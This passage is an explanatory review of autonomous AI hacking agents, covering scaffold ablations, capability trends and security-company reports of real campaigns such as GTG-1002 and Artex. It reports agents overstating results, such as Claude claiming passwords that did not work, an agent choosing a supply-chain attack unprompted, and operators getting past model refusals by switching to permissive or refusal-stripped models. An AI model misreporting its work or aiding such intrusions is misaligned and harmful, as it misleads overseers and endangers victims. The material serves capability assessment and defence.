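A high difficulty score makes the agent less likely to choose that branch, because the scaffold subtracts half the difficulty from the branch's overall rating. The score also affects what the agent does if it chooses the branch. Above 0.6, it gathers more information before attacking; below 0.3, it attacks; in between, the model decides whether to attack or keep looking. At 0.71, the agent would look for better evidence. If it found enough to raise *E* from 0.3 to 0.7, the difficulty would fall to 0.59, and the choice would be left to the model.

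If the score stays above 0.8 after three attempts, the agent drops the branch. It can reopen the branch later if it finds something that might help, such as a password.

The exact weights don't matter much. On 30 practice attempts, the agent completed 71.2% of subtasks with four equal weights and 73.8% with the chosen ones. Removing the difficulty penalty from the rule for choosing branches had a somewhat larger effect, lowering the figure to 68.4%. This tests planning more directly than most experiments do, since nothing else changed. However, the researchers chose the penalty using the same 30 attempts, so its benefit would probably be smaller on new targets.

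### Tools, planning and memory

To measure what each part of PentestGPT v2 contributed, the researchers started with a plain terminal and added the parts one at a time. The tests used GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning:

| Agent | Web tasks solved | Practice machines fully taken over | Hosts taken on the five-host network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain terminal | 54% | 8 of 13 | 2 |
| With tools | 68% | 9 of 13 | 2 |
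| With tools and planning | 77% | 11 of 13 | 3 |
| With tools, planning and memory | 85% | 12 of 13 | 4 |

On the five-host network, only planning and memory helped, and each added one host. This fits the idea that planning matters more on longer attacks, but one host is a small difference. The full agent took over the same four hosts in all three trials, so its score probably wasn't luck. But the trials all used the same network, so they don't show how the agent would do on another.

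The web tasks fit the failure analysis less well. Better tools fixed only about 30% of the failures on these tasks, but they should have fixed most of them if 68% came from missing tools and knowledge. Planning and memory together added 17 points, while better tools added 14. This may be because GPT-5.2 made fewer basic mistakes with tools than the older models in the failure analysis.

How much credit each part gets also depends on the order in which the researchers added them. The nine points for planning on web tasks measure what it adds to an agent that already has good tools but no separate memory. Planning might have added less to an agent with a plain terminal, because a good choice of attack doesn't help an agent that can't carry it out. It might have added more with the memory already in place. The researchers tested four of the eight possible combinations of the three parts.

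The parts also do more than their names suggest. The "tools" include a searchable collection of attack guides and ready-made action sequences, so some of their 14 points should be credited to supplied knowledge. The "memory" keeps track of progress, which is part of planning on a broad definition.

The logs show that the new agent changed course sooner than the original PentestGPT. On the 13 practice machines, it followed a line of attack for an average of 5.1 steps before switching, compared with 12.4 for the older agent. At that rate, it could try about ten lines of attack in 50 steps instead of about four.

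On one machine, the original PentestGPT obtained a scrambled password and tried 47 times to crack it. The new agent also failed to crack it, but its rising difficulty score made it look for another way past the login. It then used a document from its collection to identify a possible weakness in how the site compared passwords. To succeed, the agent needed both the planner to move it off cracking and the document to find an alternative.

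The same rule can make an agent give up too soon. The one practice machine that PentestGPT v2 failed to take over used a custom communication protocol with no public documentation. The agent correctly identified the protocol as a possible way in, failed three times and dropped it. It couldn't use its score to tell a hopeless attack from an unfamiliar one, since both produce weak evidence and early failures.

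Deng and colleagues argue that planning will remain valuable as models improve, but that many features of older agents will not. When they switched the older agents to newer models, the agents' scores moved closer together.

### A team of specialists

Zhu and colleagues tested whether dividing the work among several agents could correct GPT-4's tendency to stick with one attack. In their system, a planning agent explores a website and decides which parts look vulnerable. A manager then chooses among six hacking agents, four of which each specialise in one kind of flaw, and passes on findings from earlier runs. The manager also decides when to switch to a different kind of attack, so the specialists don't have to.

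They tested the team on 14 flaws in real web software, all disclosed after GPT-4's training data ended, and did not give it descriptions of the flaws. The team succeeded in 18% of single attempts and exploited 42% of the flaws within five attempts. They mainly compared it with the single agent from their one-day study, also run without descriptions.

On single attempts, the team improved on earlier scaffolds by up to 4.3 times, which is the paper's headline result. Over five attempts, the team exploited twice as many flaws as the single agent. If both made five attempts at each flaw, the reported single-attempt rates correspond to about 13 successes for the team and three for the single agent, so the 4.3 figure is based on very few single-agent successes.

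Zhu and colleagues also removed parts of the team. They report most of the effects as ratios, which imply roughly these success rates:

| Agent, using GPT-4 | Single attempts | Within five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full team | 18% | 42% |
| Team without documents | 9% | 34% |
| Team with one general agent instead of specialists | 9% | 21% |
| Specialists chosen at random | 1% | 7% |
| Single agent | 4% | 21% |

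Replacing the planner and manager with a random choice of specialists reduced performance the most. The specialists kept their tools and documents, so this test separates planning from expertise better than the Incalmo ablations do. But random choice is a very weak substitute for a planner, and it did worse than a single agent. A fairer test would have run the specialists in a fixed order, or let one ordinary agent choose among them.

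The hacking team's advantage seems to have come from dividing the work to suit the task and giving its specialist agents relevant documents, not just from having several agents. MetaGPT, a general-purpose team of agents, exploited none of the 14 flaws.

One example shows how the manager helped. The manager first sent the cross-site scripting specialist to explore a website, and the specialist logged in but stopped with a list of ideas. On its second run it found a flaw that wasn't the one being tested, and on its third it found the right one. These runs had found most of the site's useful features in its administration pages, so the manager later sent another specialist straight there, and that specialist exploited a second flaw.

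The team also did no better with o3, a model designed for more extended reasoning. It exploited 36% of the flaws within five attempts, compared with 42% for GPT-4, but this difference of one flaw out of 14 is too small to show that o3 was worse. In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the documents without adapting them to the website, which shows that supplied knowledge can interfere with sensible planning.

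### Plans from experts and plans from agents

If planning is the main obstacle, giving an agent a good plan should remove most of its difficulties. Mamun and colleagues tested this on a simulated Windows network, where an agent with access to one machine had to reach a protected file on another. They gave the agents different amounts of help in two scenarios, the second of which involved more moves between machines.

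In the expert-plan condition, the agent received a fixed list of nine or ten tasks and a way to check each one. In the self-planned condition, it received background facts about the network and wrote its own list. In the autonomous condition, it had only the goal and what it could see from its first machine, so it had to map the network as well as plan the attack. A second copy of the model judged whether the agent had completed each task.

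The table gives the share of tasks completed, with the results for the first scenario before those for the second:

| Model | Expert plan | Own plan | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100%, 60% | 50%, 20% | 80%, 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100%, 60% | 95%, 40% | 25%, 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100%, 50% | 46%, 13% | 20%, 19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 33%, 40% | 56%, 18% | 36%, 27% |

A fifth model, DeepSeek V3.2, completed one of nine tasks with the expert plan and two of ten with its own. It couldn't run autonomously.

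Expert plans usually gave the best results, and three models completed the whole first scenario when given one. Plans the agents wrote themselves were much less dependable. Agents using them did better than those in the autonomous condition in only four of the eight comparisons, even though they had started with more information.

These percentages are only a rough guide. They come from the best of several runs, so they don't show how often each agent failed. Each agent also wrote its own list of between nine and 20 tasks, and an agent that splits easy work into many small tasks can score higher without getting any closer to the file. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 19 of its 20 tasks in the first scenario and failed to obtain the administrator's password, but it reached the file by another route.

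An expert plan also supplies knowledge of where the network is weak, for example when it lists searching for a particular kind of file, recovering its password and using that password on another machine. Incalmo has the same problem, although here the agents at least had to produce the commands themselves.

In the second scenario, no model completed more than six of the ten tasks, even with the expert plan. Mamun and colleagues conclude that carrying out and checking the steps is often harder than forming the plan. One task took nine attempts because the agent kept formatting its commands incorrectly, which a better list of tasks wouldn't have fixed.

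Other failures are harder to classify. Several agents acted as if they had an administrator's password after the judge had ruled that they hadn't obtained one. One reused an old password on a new machine, and the attack ended when it didn't work. Mamun and colleagues treat these as problems of execution and verification, while Deng and colleagues would probably count them as failures to keep track of the attack, and therefore as planning failures. Part of the disagreement over how much planning matters comes from different definitions of planning.

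## The case that the model matters most

When Bouchari and colleagues switched a simple agent from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, it solved more than twice as many web-hacking tasks. Adding a planner and an evaluator didn't raise the total further. Results like these support the view that the model matters most, and that a strong model needs little more than a loop and a terminal.

On this view, much of what researchers built into early hacking agents made up for weaknesses that later models don't have. Deng and colleagues give several examples in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* Early models could fit little text in their context, so agents summarised their history. The models followed long instructions poorly, so researchers divided the work among several agents. The models also knew little about security tools, so agents retrieved the manuals. If newer models no longer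 have these problems, elaborate scaffolds should lose their advantage.

General-purpose coding agents do about as well as some specialised ones. Bouchari and colleagues also gave their 30 tasks to Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, and it solved 19 in one run per task. The GPT-5 agents solved 15 to 18 per run on average, and reached 19 only when three runs were combined. Claude Code used a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the scaffold's effect. But it struggled with the same kinds of flaw as the specialised agents, such as mistakes in a website's business rules.

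### A plain agent in 2024

In December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues at the research group Palisade used a fairly simple agent to solve 81 of 85 (95%) high-school-level capture-the-flag tasks from InterCode. GPT-4o wrote a thought and then a command on each turn, for up to 30 turns, and a stronger model, o1-preview, wrote a plan partway through. A more elaborate agent that explored several branches at once did no better.

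The researchers then changed one part of the agent at a time:

| Change | Tasks solved (of 85) |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for thoughts and actions | 71 |
| No structured output | 73 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra software packages | 78 |
| 10-second limit on commands instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| GPT-4o instead of o1-preview for planning | 79 |

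Switching to a smaller model caused the largest drop, with ten fewer tasks solved. Removing structured output, a feature that makes the model write its commands in a fixed format, lowered the total by eight. The other changes each lowered it by two to four, which could be chance. The full agent also had five attempts at each task and solved nearly every task, so it could lose a useful part without its score falling much.

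The same study contains strong evidence that scaffolds matter. In InterCode's original scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 tasks with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. That scaffold allowed only ten turns, showed the model its last five steps and cut each result to 500 characters. In the improved scaffold, GPT-4o did all the work, including the planning, and solved 79 tasks with five attempts at each. GPT-4o therefore solved 36 more tasks with the better scaffold, despite having half as many attempts, while switching to GPT-4o-mini reduced the number solved by only ten.

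None of the improvements was complicated, so the study supports the claim that a simple scaffold can be enough. It does not support going further and saying that the scaffold hardly matters.

The original scaffold also gave a misleading impression of which model was better. GPT-4 solved 40 tasks with it on one attempt, 14 more than the newer GPT-4o. Formatting may explain part of the gap, because Turtayev and colleagues found that structured output helped GPT-4o write valid commands and submit flags correctly.

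Some of the 95% may come from memory of training data. When Turtayev and colleagues told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, it got nine right, though seven of those seemed easy enough to solve in a turn or two. In another case, an agent working on one task used a web address that belonged to a different task. They suspect that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but they couldn't confirm it.

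### Newer models in the same scaffold

Dhakal and colleagues measured the effect of the model more directly by running Codex with three successive OpenAI models. Codex went through the same 104 web-hacking tasks twice with each one. The researchers compared its scores with published results for two specialised systems, PentestGPT v2 and MAPTA, which divides the work among three roles:

| Model | Codex, average of two passes | Codex, solved in either pass | Specialised system |
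|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | 76.9% (MAPTA) |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | 85.0% (PentestGPT v2) |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | not tested |

Each new model added 12.5 percentage points. The specialised systems outperformed Codex by 9.6 points with GPT-5 and 5.2 points with GPT-5.2, and a second pass with Codex made up the difference. MAPTA cost $0.21 per task, compared with $0.27 for Codex.

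The spending limit rose with each model, from $0.75 per task for GPT-5 to $5 for GPT-5.5, but the higher limit doesn't explain most of the gain. GPT-5.5 would still have solved 89 tasks within the $0.75 limit, while GPT-5 solved 81 over both its passes.

Newer models may do better partly because they saw more discussion of these public tasks in training. Dhakal and colleagues planted new flags for each run, so an agent couldn't succeed by reciting a memorised flag, but it could still remember how to reach one.

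The study also shows that switching between general-purpose scaffolds can change performance more than switching between successive models. With GPT-5, Codex averaged 67% per pass, OpenCode 53% and Pi 50%. Codex cost more than twice as much to run because the other two stopped sooner on tasks they failed. OpenAI designed Codex to work with its own models. A good coding agent may already persist after a failure or try another approach, which researchers count as part of planning in specialised systems.

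### Nineteen models on 300 servers

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison of models in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*. They tested 19 models in one scaffold on 300 servers. Each server ran one program with a known flaw and either one or three programs without known flaws. The agent received only the server's address and had to gain control of the server within 40 minutes or 40 steps. Its tools included a port scanner, a program that identifies website software, and the Metasploit collection of exploits. Each model had three attempts at each server.

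Success rates ranged from 10.7% for Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, to 69.3% for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. The number of other programs on the server made little difference.

Fourteen of the models also had scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability. These scores had a correlation with hacking success of 0.89 on the servers with two programs and 0.83 on those with four. Squaring these figures shows that general ability statistically accounts for about 70% to 80% of the variation in success between models. This doesn't show how much the scaffold matters, because all the models had the same one.

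The sample is also less varied than it looks, because Luo and colleagues built ten servers for each of 30 flaws, changing only the programs around the flaw. A model that can't exploit a particular flaw will probably fail on all ten of its servers.

The researchers attributed 46% of the agents' failures to inadequate tools and 42% to the model's misuse of tools. They conclude that tools, rather than reasoning, now limit the best models. But misusing a tool can itself be a weakness of the model. For example, some agents scanned only the default range of ports, missed the vulnerable program, and spent the rest of the attempt on a secure one. A more careful model would have scanned the other ports.

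In other cases, no model could have succeeded with its tools because Metasploit contained no exploit for the flaw, so better tools would probably have raised the top score above 69.3%.

The tools also supplied knowledge the models lacked. Gemini 3 Pro exploited a flaw that became public in April 2025, three months after the model's training data ended. It identified the vulnerable program, searched Metasploit for the program's name and ran the exploit it found. The model still had to recognise which program to search for.

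### Do better models make scaffolds interchangeable?

If strong models make elaborate scaffolds unnecessary, agents with different scaffolds should get similar scores when they use the same strong model. Deng and colleagues tested five older hacking systems on the 104 web tasks with GPT-4o and GPT-5, and later ran four of them with GPT-5.2 using extended reasoning. These are the percentages of tasks they solved:

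| System | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 27 | 42 | 53 |
| AutoPT | 28 | 40 | 50 |
| PentestAgent | 34 | 49 | 61 |
| VulnBot | 39 | 45 | 56 |
| Cochise | 34 | 43 | not tested |
| Gap between best and worst | 12 | 9 | 11 |

Deng and colleagues report that the relative gap between the best and worst systems narrowed by about half from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The best system solved 44% more tasks than the worst with GPT-4o, and 22.5% more with GPT-5. In percentage points, the gap fell only from 12 to nine. Most of the relative change came from higher scores overall. If the worst system had scored 40% and the best had kept its 12-point lead, the relative gap would still have fallen to 30%.

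The gap was 11 points with GPT-5.2 and 8 to 10 points with the other recent models tested. The later results are averages of three trials and the earlier ones are the best of three, so the two sets aren't exactly comparable. Even so, the results show little sign that the gap is closing.

Deng and colleagues report that, on 13 practice machines, the gap between the best and worst systems narrowed from two machines to one with GPT-5, when each system took over seven or eight. These figures leave out Cochise, a system designed for Windows networks, which took over four machines with either model. If Cochise is included, the gap widened from two machines to four.

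Better models reduced the advantage of some scaffolds but not others. VulnBot beat PentestGPT by 12 points with GPT-4o but by only three with either GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. PentestAgent beat PentestGPT by seven or eight points with all three models. Deng and colleagues list document retrieval among the features that better models should make less useful. PentestAgent uses retrieval, so its steady lead is some evidence against their view, although the two systems differ in other ways.

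A wider comparison of scaffolds for GPT-5.2 shows even larger differences. The four older systems solved 50% to 61% of the web tasks, Codex about 80% and PentestGPT v2 85%. The comparison is rough because different teams ran the tests with different budgets. But a 35-point range with the same model suggests that the scaffold still matters a great deal. Complexity also seems a poor guide to a scaffold's quality, since Codex, a general coding agent, did much better than the four older systems, which were built for hacking.

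Research on programming agents gives more support to the idea that scaffolds are converging. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, compares scores on a standard set of programming tasks. Scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% across scaffolds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% with Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The second range covers just three scaffolds and mixes two models, so the comparison isn't strict. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three newer models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks, and found that the scaffold mainly affected cost. Kimi K3 used twice as much text per solved task with only a terminal as in Pi, which also has dedicated tools for reading and editing files.

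Tests of more general skills suggest the opposite. GAIA is a set of questions that require an assistant to do things like search the web and read files. Before running the experiment in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the results contradicted this. Changing the scaffold shifted Claude Opus's score by up to 28 points, and on harder questions the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds.

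Programming may be a special case. AI companies train their models heavily on programming in a terminal, so the models may need less help from a scaffold there. Hacking a website resembles programming in many ways, but moving through a company's network may not.

### A network attack without the toolkit

Attacks on whole networks are where elaborate scaffolds have helped most. In the Incalmo experiments, older models rarely succeeded without expert-written modules. In a 2026 update, Anthropic tested whether a newer model could manage with standard tools. One of the tests was a simulation of the 2017 breach of Equifax, a credit agency, in which the attackers broke into a web server and used it to reach databases:

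| Model and tools | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, standard tools | Gave up without finding the target network |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Incalmo toolkit | Stole data from all 48 databases |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard tools | Succeeded in two of five trials, stealing data from at least two databases |

Without the toolkit, Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, concluded the environment was too restricted and stopped. It completed the attack with the toolkit, which shows that it could choose sensible steps when other software carried them out. Sonnet 4.5 recognised the vulnerable software on the web server and wrote a working exploit for the flaw without looking anything up.

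The new model, Sonnet 4.5, supplied part of what the toolkit had provided, including knowledge of the flaw. It probably learned about the flaw in training, since the flaw had been public for years and had caused a famous breach. It might have done much worse against a recent or obscure flaw.

Sonnet 4.5 was also still far from replacing the whole toolkit. It failed in three of its five trials without the toolkit, and the older model stole far more data with the toolkit than Anthropic reports for Sonnet 4.5 without it. On five of the nine networks tested, Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress without the toolkit. None of the networks had active defences.

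### When the value of a feature depends on the model

Some features are useless to a weak model and very useful to a strong one. The InterCode database scores are a clear example when arranged by model and by loop:

| Model | Without the loop | With the loop | Gain from the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarChat-16B | 8.9% | 9.7% | 0.8 points |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 73.7% | 64.6 points |
| Gain from using GPT-4 | 0.2 points | 64.0 points | |

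GPT-4 and the loop together raised the score by 64.8 points, although neither did much alone.

Statisticians call this an interaction, which means that the effect of one factor depends on another. Its size is the difference between the two gains from the loop:

(73.7 − 9.1) − (9.7 − 8.9) = 63.8 points

Of the 64.8-point rise, only 0.2 points came from changing the model alone and 0.8 from adding the loop alone. The other 63.8 required both, so there is no sensible way to divide them between the model and the scaffold.

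An interaction can also be negative, when a better model makes a feature less useful. For example, VulnBot's lead over PentestGPT fell from 12 points with GPT-4o to three with GPT-5, an interaction of −9 points. VulnBot's scaffold and the better model were partly substitutes, while GPT-4 and the loop in InterCode were complements.

Most features could help a stronger model either more or less than a weaker one, depending on the models. For example, a planner that writes good plans may help a model that can't plan, but only if the model can carry them out. A slightly better model might gain more from the planner, and a much better one might not need it.

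Wang and colleagues came close to testing an interaction between model and agent on hacking tasks in December 2025. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 had done much better than four specialised systems on 120 vulnerable practice targets. To find out why, they ran Sonnet 4.5 in Open Interpreter, another general-purpose agent, and then ran Claude Code with OpenAI's o4-mini. With either combination, the agent never got as far as confirming a specific weakness on any target. It sometimes stopped to ask for human help, and it wasted steps, for example by creating unnecessary files.

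Wang and colleagues conclude that the strong performance came from the combination of agent and model. Their results fit this conclusion, but they tried only one substitute for each, and a different agent or model might have done well. Poor compatibility may explain some of the failures, because Anthropic built Claude Code for its own models. Wang and colleagues also didn't report a test of Open Interpreter with o4-mini, which they would need to calculate the interaction between agent and model.

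OpenAI's o4-mini also made little progress in Codex, which OpenAI built. This suggests that its failure in Claude Code was partly due to the model itself, not only to using another company's scaffold.

Different scaffolds may also help the same model solve different tasks. In Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' comparison, the best single scaffold solved 15 of 33 tasks, and the four scaffolds solved 17 between them. When agents in different scaffolds shared what they found, they solved 19. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports a stronger effect outside hacking, on tasks that involve reproducing the results of scientific papers. For both Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, every task was solved with at least one of the scaffolds.

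Some of this is luck, however, because using several scaffolds also gives the model several attempts. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 of the 104 web tasks on each of two passes but 81 across both, with the same scaffold. Trying again therefore raised its score by about 16%, while the increase from 15 to 17 over four scaffolds is about 13%. The rise to 19 with shared findings is more interesting, but it could also be chance.

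### Current models and larger budgets

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked how hacking ability changes while the test conditions stay the same. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a simple scaffold and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. It estimates how long a task can be, in terms of the time a human expert would need, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows by a factor of

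2^(12 / 4.7) ≈ 5.9

each year. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than this trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, each estimated to take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. The tasks had become too easy to measure how much further it could go.

Newer models have also improved on long attacks, where planning seemed to matter most in earlier experiments. In one AISI test, The Last Ones, an agent attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take an expert about 14 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, and nobody defends the network. AISI found that with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8.

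Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated attack. According to AISI, it did so in three of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. A later version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in three of ten. The later Mythos version was also the first model to finish a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

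Larger token budgets, which require money but no technical skill, account for some of this progress. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with a budget of 100 million tokens, about six more than with 10 million. Eighteen months of model improvements had added about eight steps at the 10-million-token budget. AISI found that progress rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of steps, with no sign of levelling off by 100 million tokens.

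AISI found that recent models gain the most from a larger token budget, probably because weaker models are more likely to get stuck and waste the extra tokens. A test with a low token limit can therefore understate a new model's lead over its predecessors. AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that the limit also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. The budget is not part of the model and is not usually listed as a scaffold feature, and many comparisons of scaffolds don't hold it constant.

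AISI also believes that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This fits the correlation that Luo and colleagues found between hacking and general ability, and would explain why general-purpose coding agents do so well at hacking.

Some of the strongest claims about new models come from the companies that make them, so outside reviews are useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but less clear evidence of a practical gain in finding them. Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, improved modestly on hacking tests.

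Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that this later OpenAI model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer, so these results may understate what the best models could do by the end of 2026. But a better model doesn't improve every part of an attack. On Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

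## What agents used in real attacks show

Experiments can show what a feature adds to an agent, but not whether attackers use it. Evidence about attackers' agents comes mainly from security companies and AI providers, which see part of an attack and reconstruct the rest. By late 2026, these companies had published enough accounts to compare attackers' agents with the ones researchers build.

### Common tools and coding agents

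In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, connected common security tools to it through the Model Context Protocol, and split the work among several Claude agents. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to attacking it. Anthropic could see the attackers' instructions and the model's output because it runs the service.

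According to teiss' *When AI becomes the attacker*, automated systems carried out "the vast majority of tactical intrusion tasks" against about 30 organisations. That phrase describes the agents' share of the work rather than their success rate, and Anthropic reported only a small number of successful intrusions. Anthropic also found that Claude exaggerated its results, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims.

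A well-funded group was behind the 2025 campaign. But in June 2026, Fadilpašić reported in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* that an intruder with little skill had breached 14 companies by having agents do the routine work. The intruder left "a few gaping holes" in the operation.

Codex did nearly as well as specialised hacking systems in Dhakal and colleagues' tests, so the case fits the view that a capable model needs little more than an ordinary scaffold. But the case doesn't show whether that view is right, because it isn't clear what else the intruder gave the agents or how well the companies had protected themselves. The number of companies the intruder tried and failed to breach is also unknown, so the success rate could be 14 out of 20 or 14 out of 2,000.

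### Inside the Artex consoles

Artex is an open-source penetration-testing system released in July 2026. The operator gives it a target and a goal, and its agents make plans, run security tools, share what they find and change tactics when something fails. Artex has no model of its own, so the operator connects one. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers were using it by August 2026. The victims include South Korean financial institutions, from which attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people.

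Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) gives an unusually direct view of how attackers use the system. The security company found 2,557 machines that were hosting Artex or had hosted it, and 1,608 of them were still live and open to the internet. Ten machines had their entire databases exposed by mistake, so Check Point could read what the operators asked for, which models they used and what the agents did on their own.

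*How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (Gibson, 2026) describes a campaign to steal cryptocurrency in which the operator set 292 objectives and gave no further instructions. The agents produced 400,791 messages, nearly 1,400 per objective, and reported 230 findings. In many of the other cases it describes, operators did little more than check progress or occasionally change priorities. The agents got into servers, databases and cloud accounts. Without an operator suggesting it, one agent found and carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through a supplier they trust.

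The cryptocurrency campaign earned nothing. Agents sometimes treated a successful reply from an online service as proof that they had stolen the money. They had working tools and got accurate feedback but misread it, much as GPT-4o did in Cybench when it submitted one piece of a flag as the whole answer. A person directing the agents more closely might have caught the mistake early.

Operators mostly chose cheap Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's Flash family. Three of the ten consoles had American models configured. Check Point saw a model's safeguards interfere only when an operator used Anthropic's Opus 5.5. That operator switched to more permissive Chinese models.

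*Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) argues that the Artex campaigns relied on mid-tier models with downloadable weights and on well-known techniques, not on the best models or on zero-day vulnerabilities. The attackers succeeded without the most capable models, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that the model matters most. But a mid-tier model in late 2026 is far more capable than GPT-4 was in early 2024. In *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026), Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks says that open-weight models are approaching the level of the leading ones. The model may still matter a great deal, and cheap models may now be capable enough for many attacks.

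### A campaign against 200 organisations

The clearest case of elaborate planning comes from CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). Vapor Panda is the security company's name for a group it links to China. The group ran Artex with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The group's control server sometimes exposed tools, target lists and records of the agents' work, and CrowdStrike recovered some of this material.

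The attacks from the server began on October 17, 2026, and the group targeted more than 200 organisations over 11 days. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) reports that a person directed a hierarchy of agents. The agents shared information, changed their approach when blocked and avoided machines that ran security software. In one intrusion, planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens.

That is 14 times the largest budget AISI gave models in its simulated network attack, although the two figures may not count the same thing. Because the scaffold resends the context on every turn, 14,000 turns with 100,000 tokens of context each would use 1.4 billion input tokens, most of them repeats. The figure shows that the group used many tokens on planning, but not that the planning was good or that a simpler agent would have failed.

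Published accounts of the campaign also differ widely on how much it achieved:

- The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations.
- The headline of Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, has the group compromising 140 "sensitive targets".

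Dividing each figure by 200 gives a success rate below 5% or as high as 70%. The two figures may measure different things, since a target could be a single system, and attackers can get into a system without anyone confirming what they did next. CrowdStrike describes extensive intrusions at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) points out that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the news story about it cites confirmation from a government or victim.

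### Forty-four agents in Japan

In October 2026 TrendAI, the business security arm of Trend Micro, published an analysis of three servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan. The servers held tools, target lists, results and command histories. The attackers relied on AI to very different degrees, which makes the servers useful to compare.

One operator used CyberStrikeAI, another open-source penetration-testing system, with 44 agents. The system automated everything from finding weaknesses to extracting data and writing reports. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that it carried out "validation activity" against at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan. This means the agents tested whether weaknesses were real, which isn't the same as breaking in. TrendAI doesn't know which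 models the operator used.

On another server, a person led the attack and used a language model to help plan it and build tools. The attacker got into a mapping server that still had its default password, and stole property records, business data and email. The third server belonged to an experienced operator who ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026 and seems to have used AI only to write tools and scripts.

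There is better evidence of theft in the human-led attack than in the CyberStrikeAI attack, which used 44 agents. But the human-led campaign lasted 24 days, while the CyberStrikeAI activity was concentrated in a short period, so the comparison doesn't show that the agents were ineffective. Counting agents is still a poor way to judge a threat. The 44 agents may also be less impressive than they sound, since a scaffold can create many "agents" by giving one model different instructions.

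Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* ("Not only ARTEX", 2026) finds that the attackers still got in through outdated systems and configuration mistakes on the public internet. Other groups have also used CyberStrikeAI. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the security company Kaspersky has described its use by hackers linked to China.

### One operator and twelve agents

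The best evidence of how such a system can go wrong comes from Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026. The security company found one operator's entire infrastructure exposed. The operator, based in Taiwan, had built a system of 12 agents with overlapping roles. Some built and maintained the infrastructure, while others looked for vulnerabilities and attacked. They used open-source penetration-testing systems and tools connected through the Model Context Protocol.

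The system targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, military systems and government emergency services. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers, and the theft of medical and other personal data.

Commercial models helped build the infrastructure but resisted every request to find or exploit vulnerabilities, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. Chinese open models also refused hacking instructions, unlike the Chinese models in the Artex consoles. The difference may come from the models themselves or from what the operators asked them to do. The operator in Taiwan turned to local models altered to remove their refusals. Acronis found that these models were less effective and lacked computing power.

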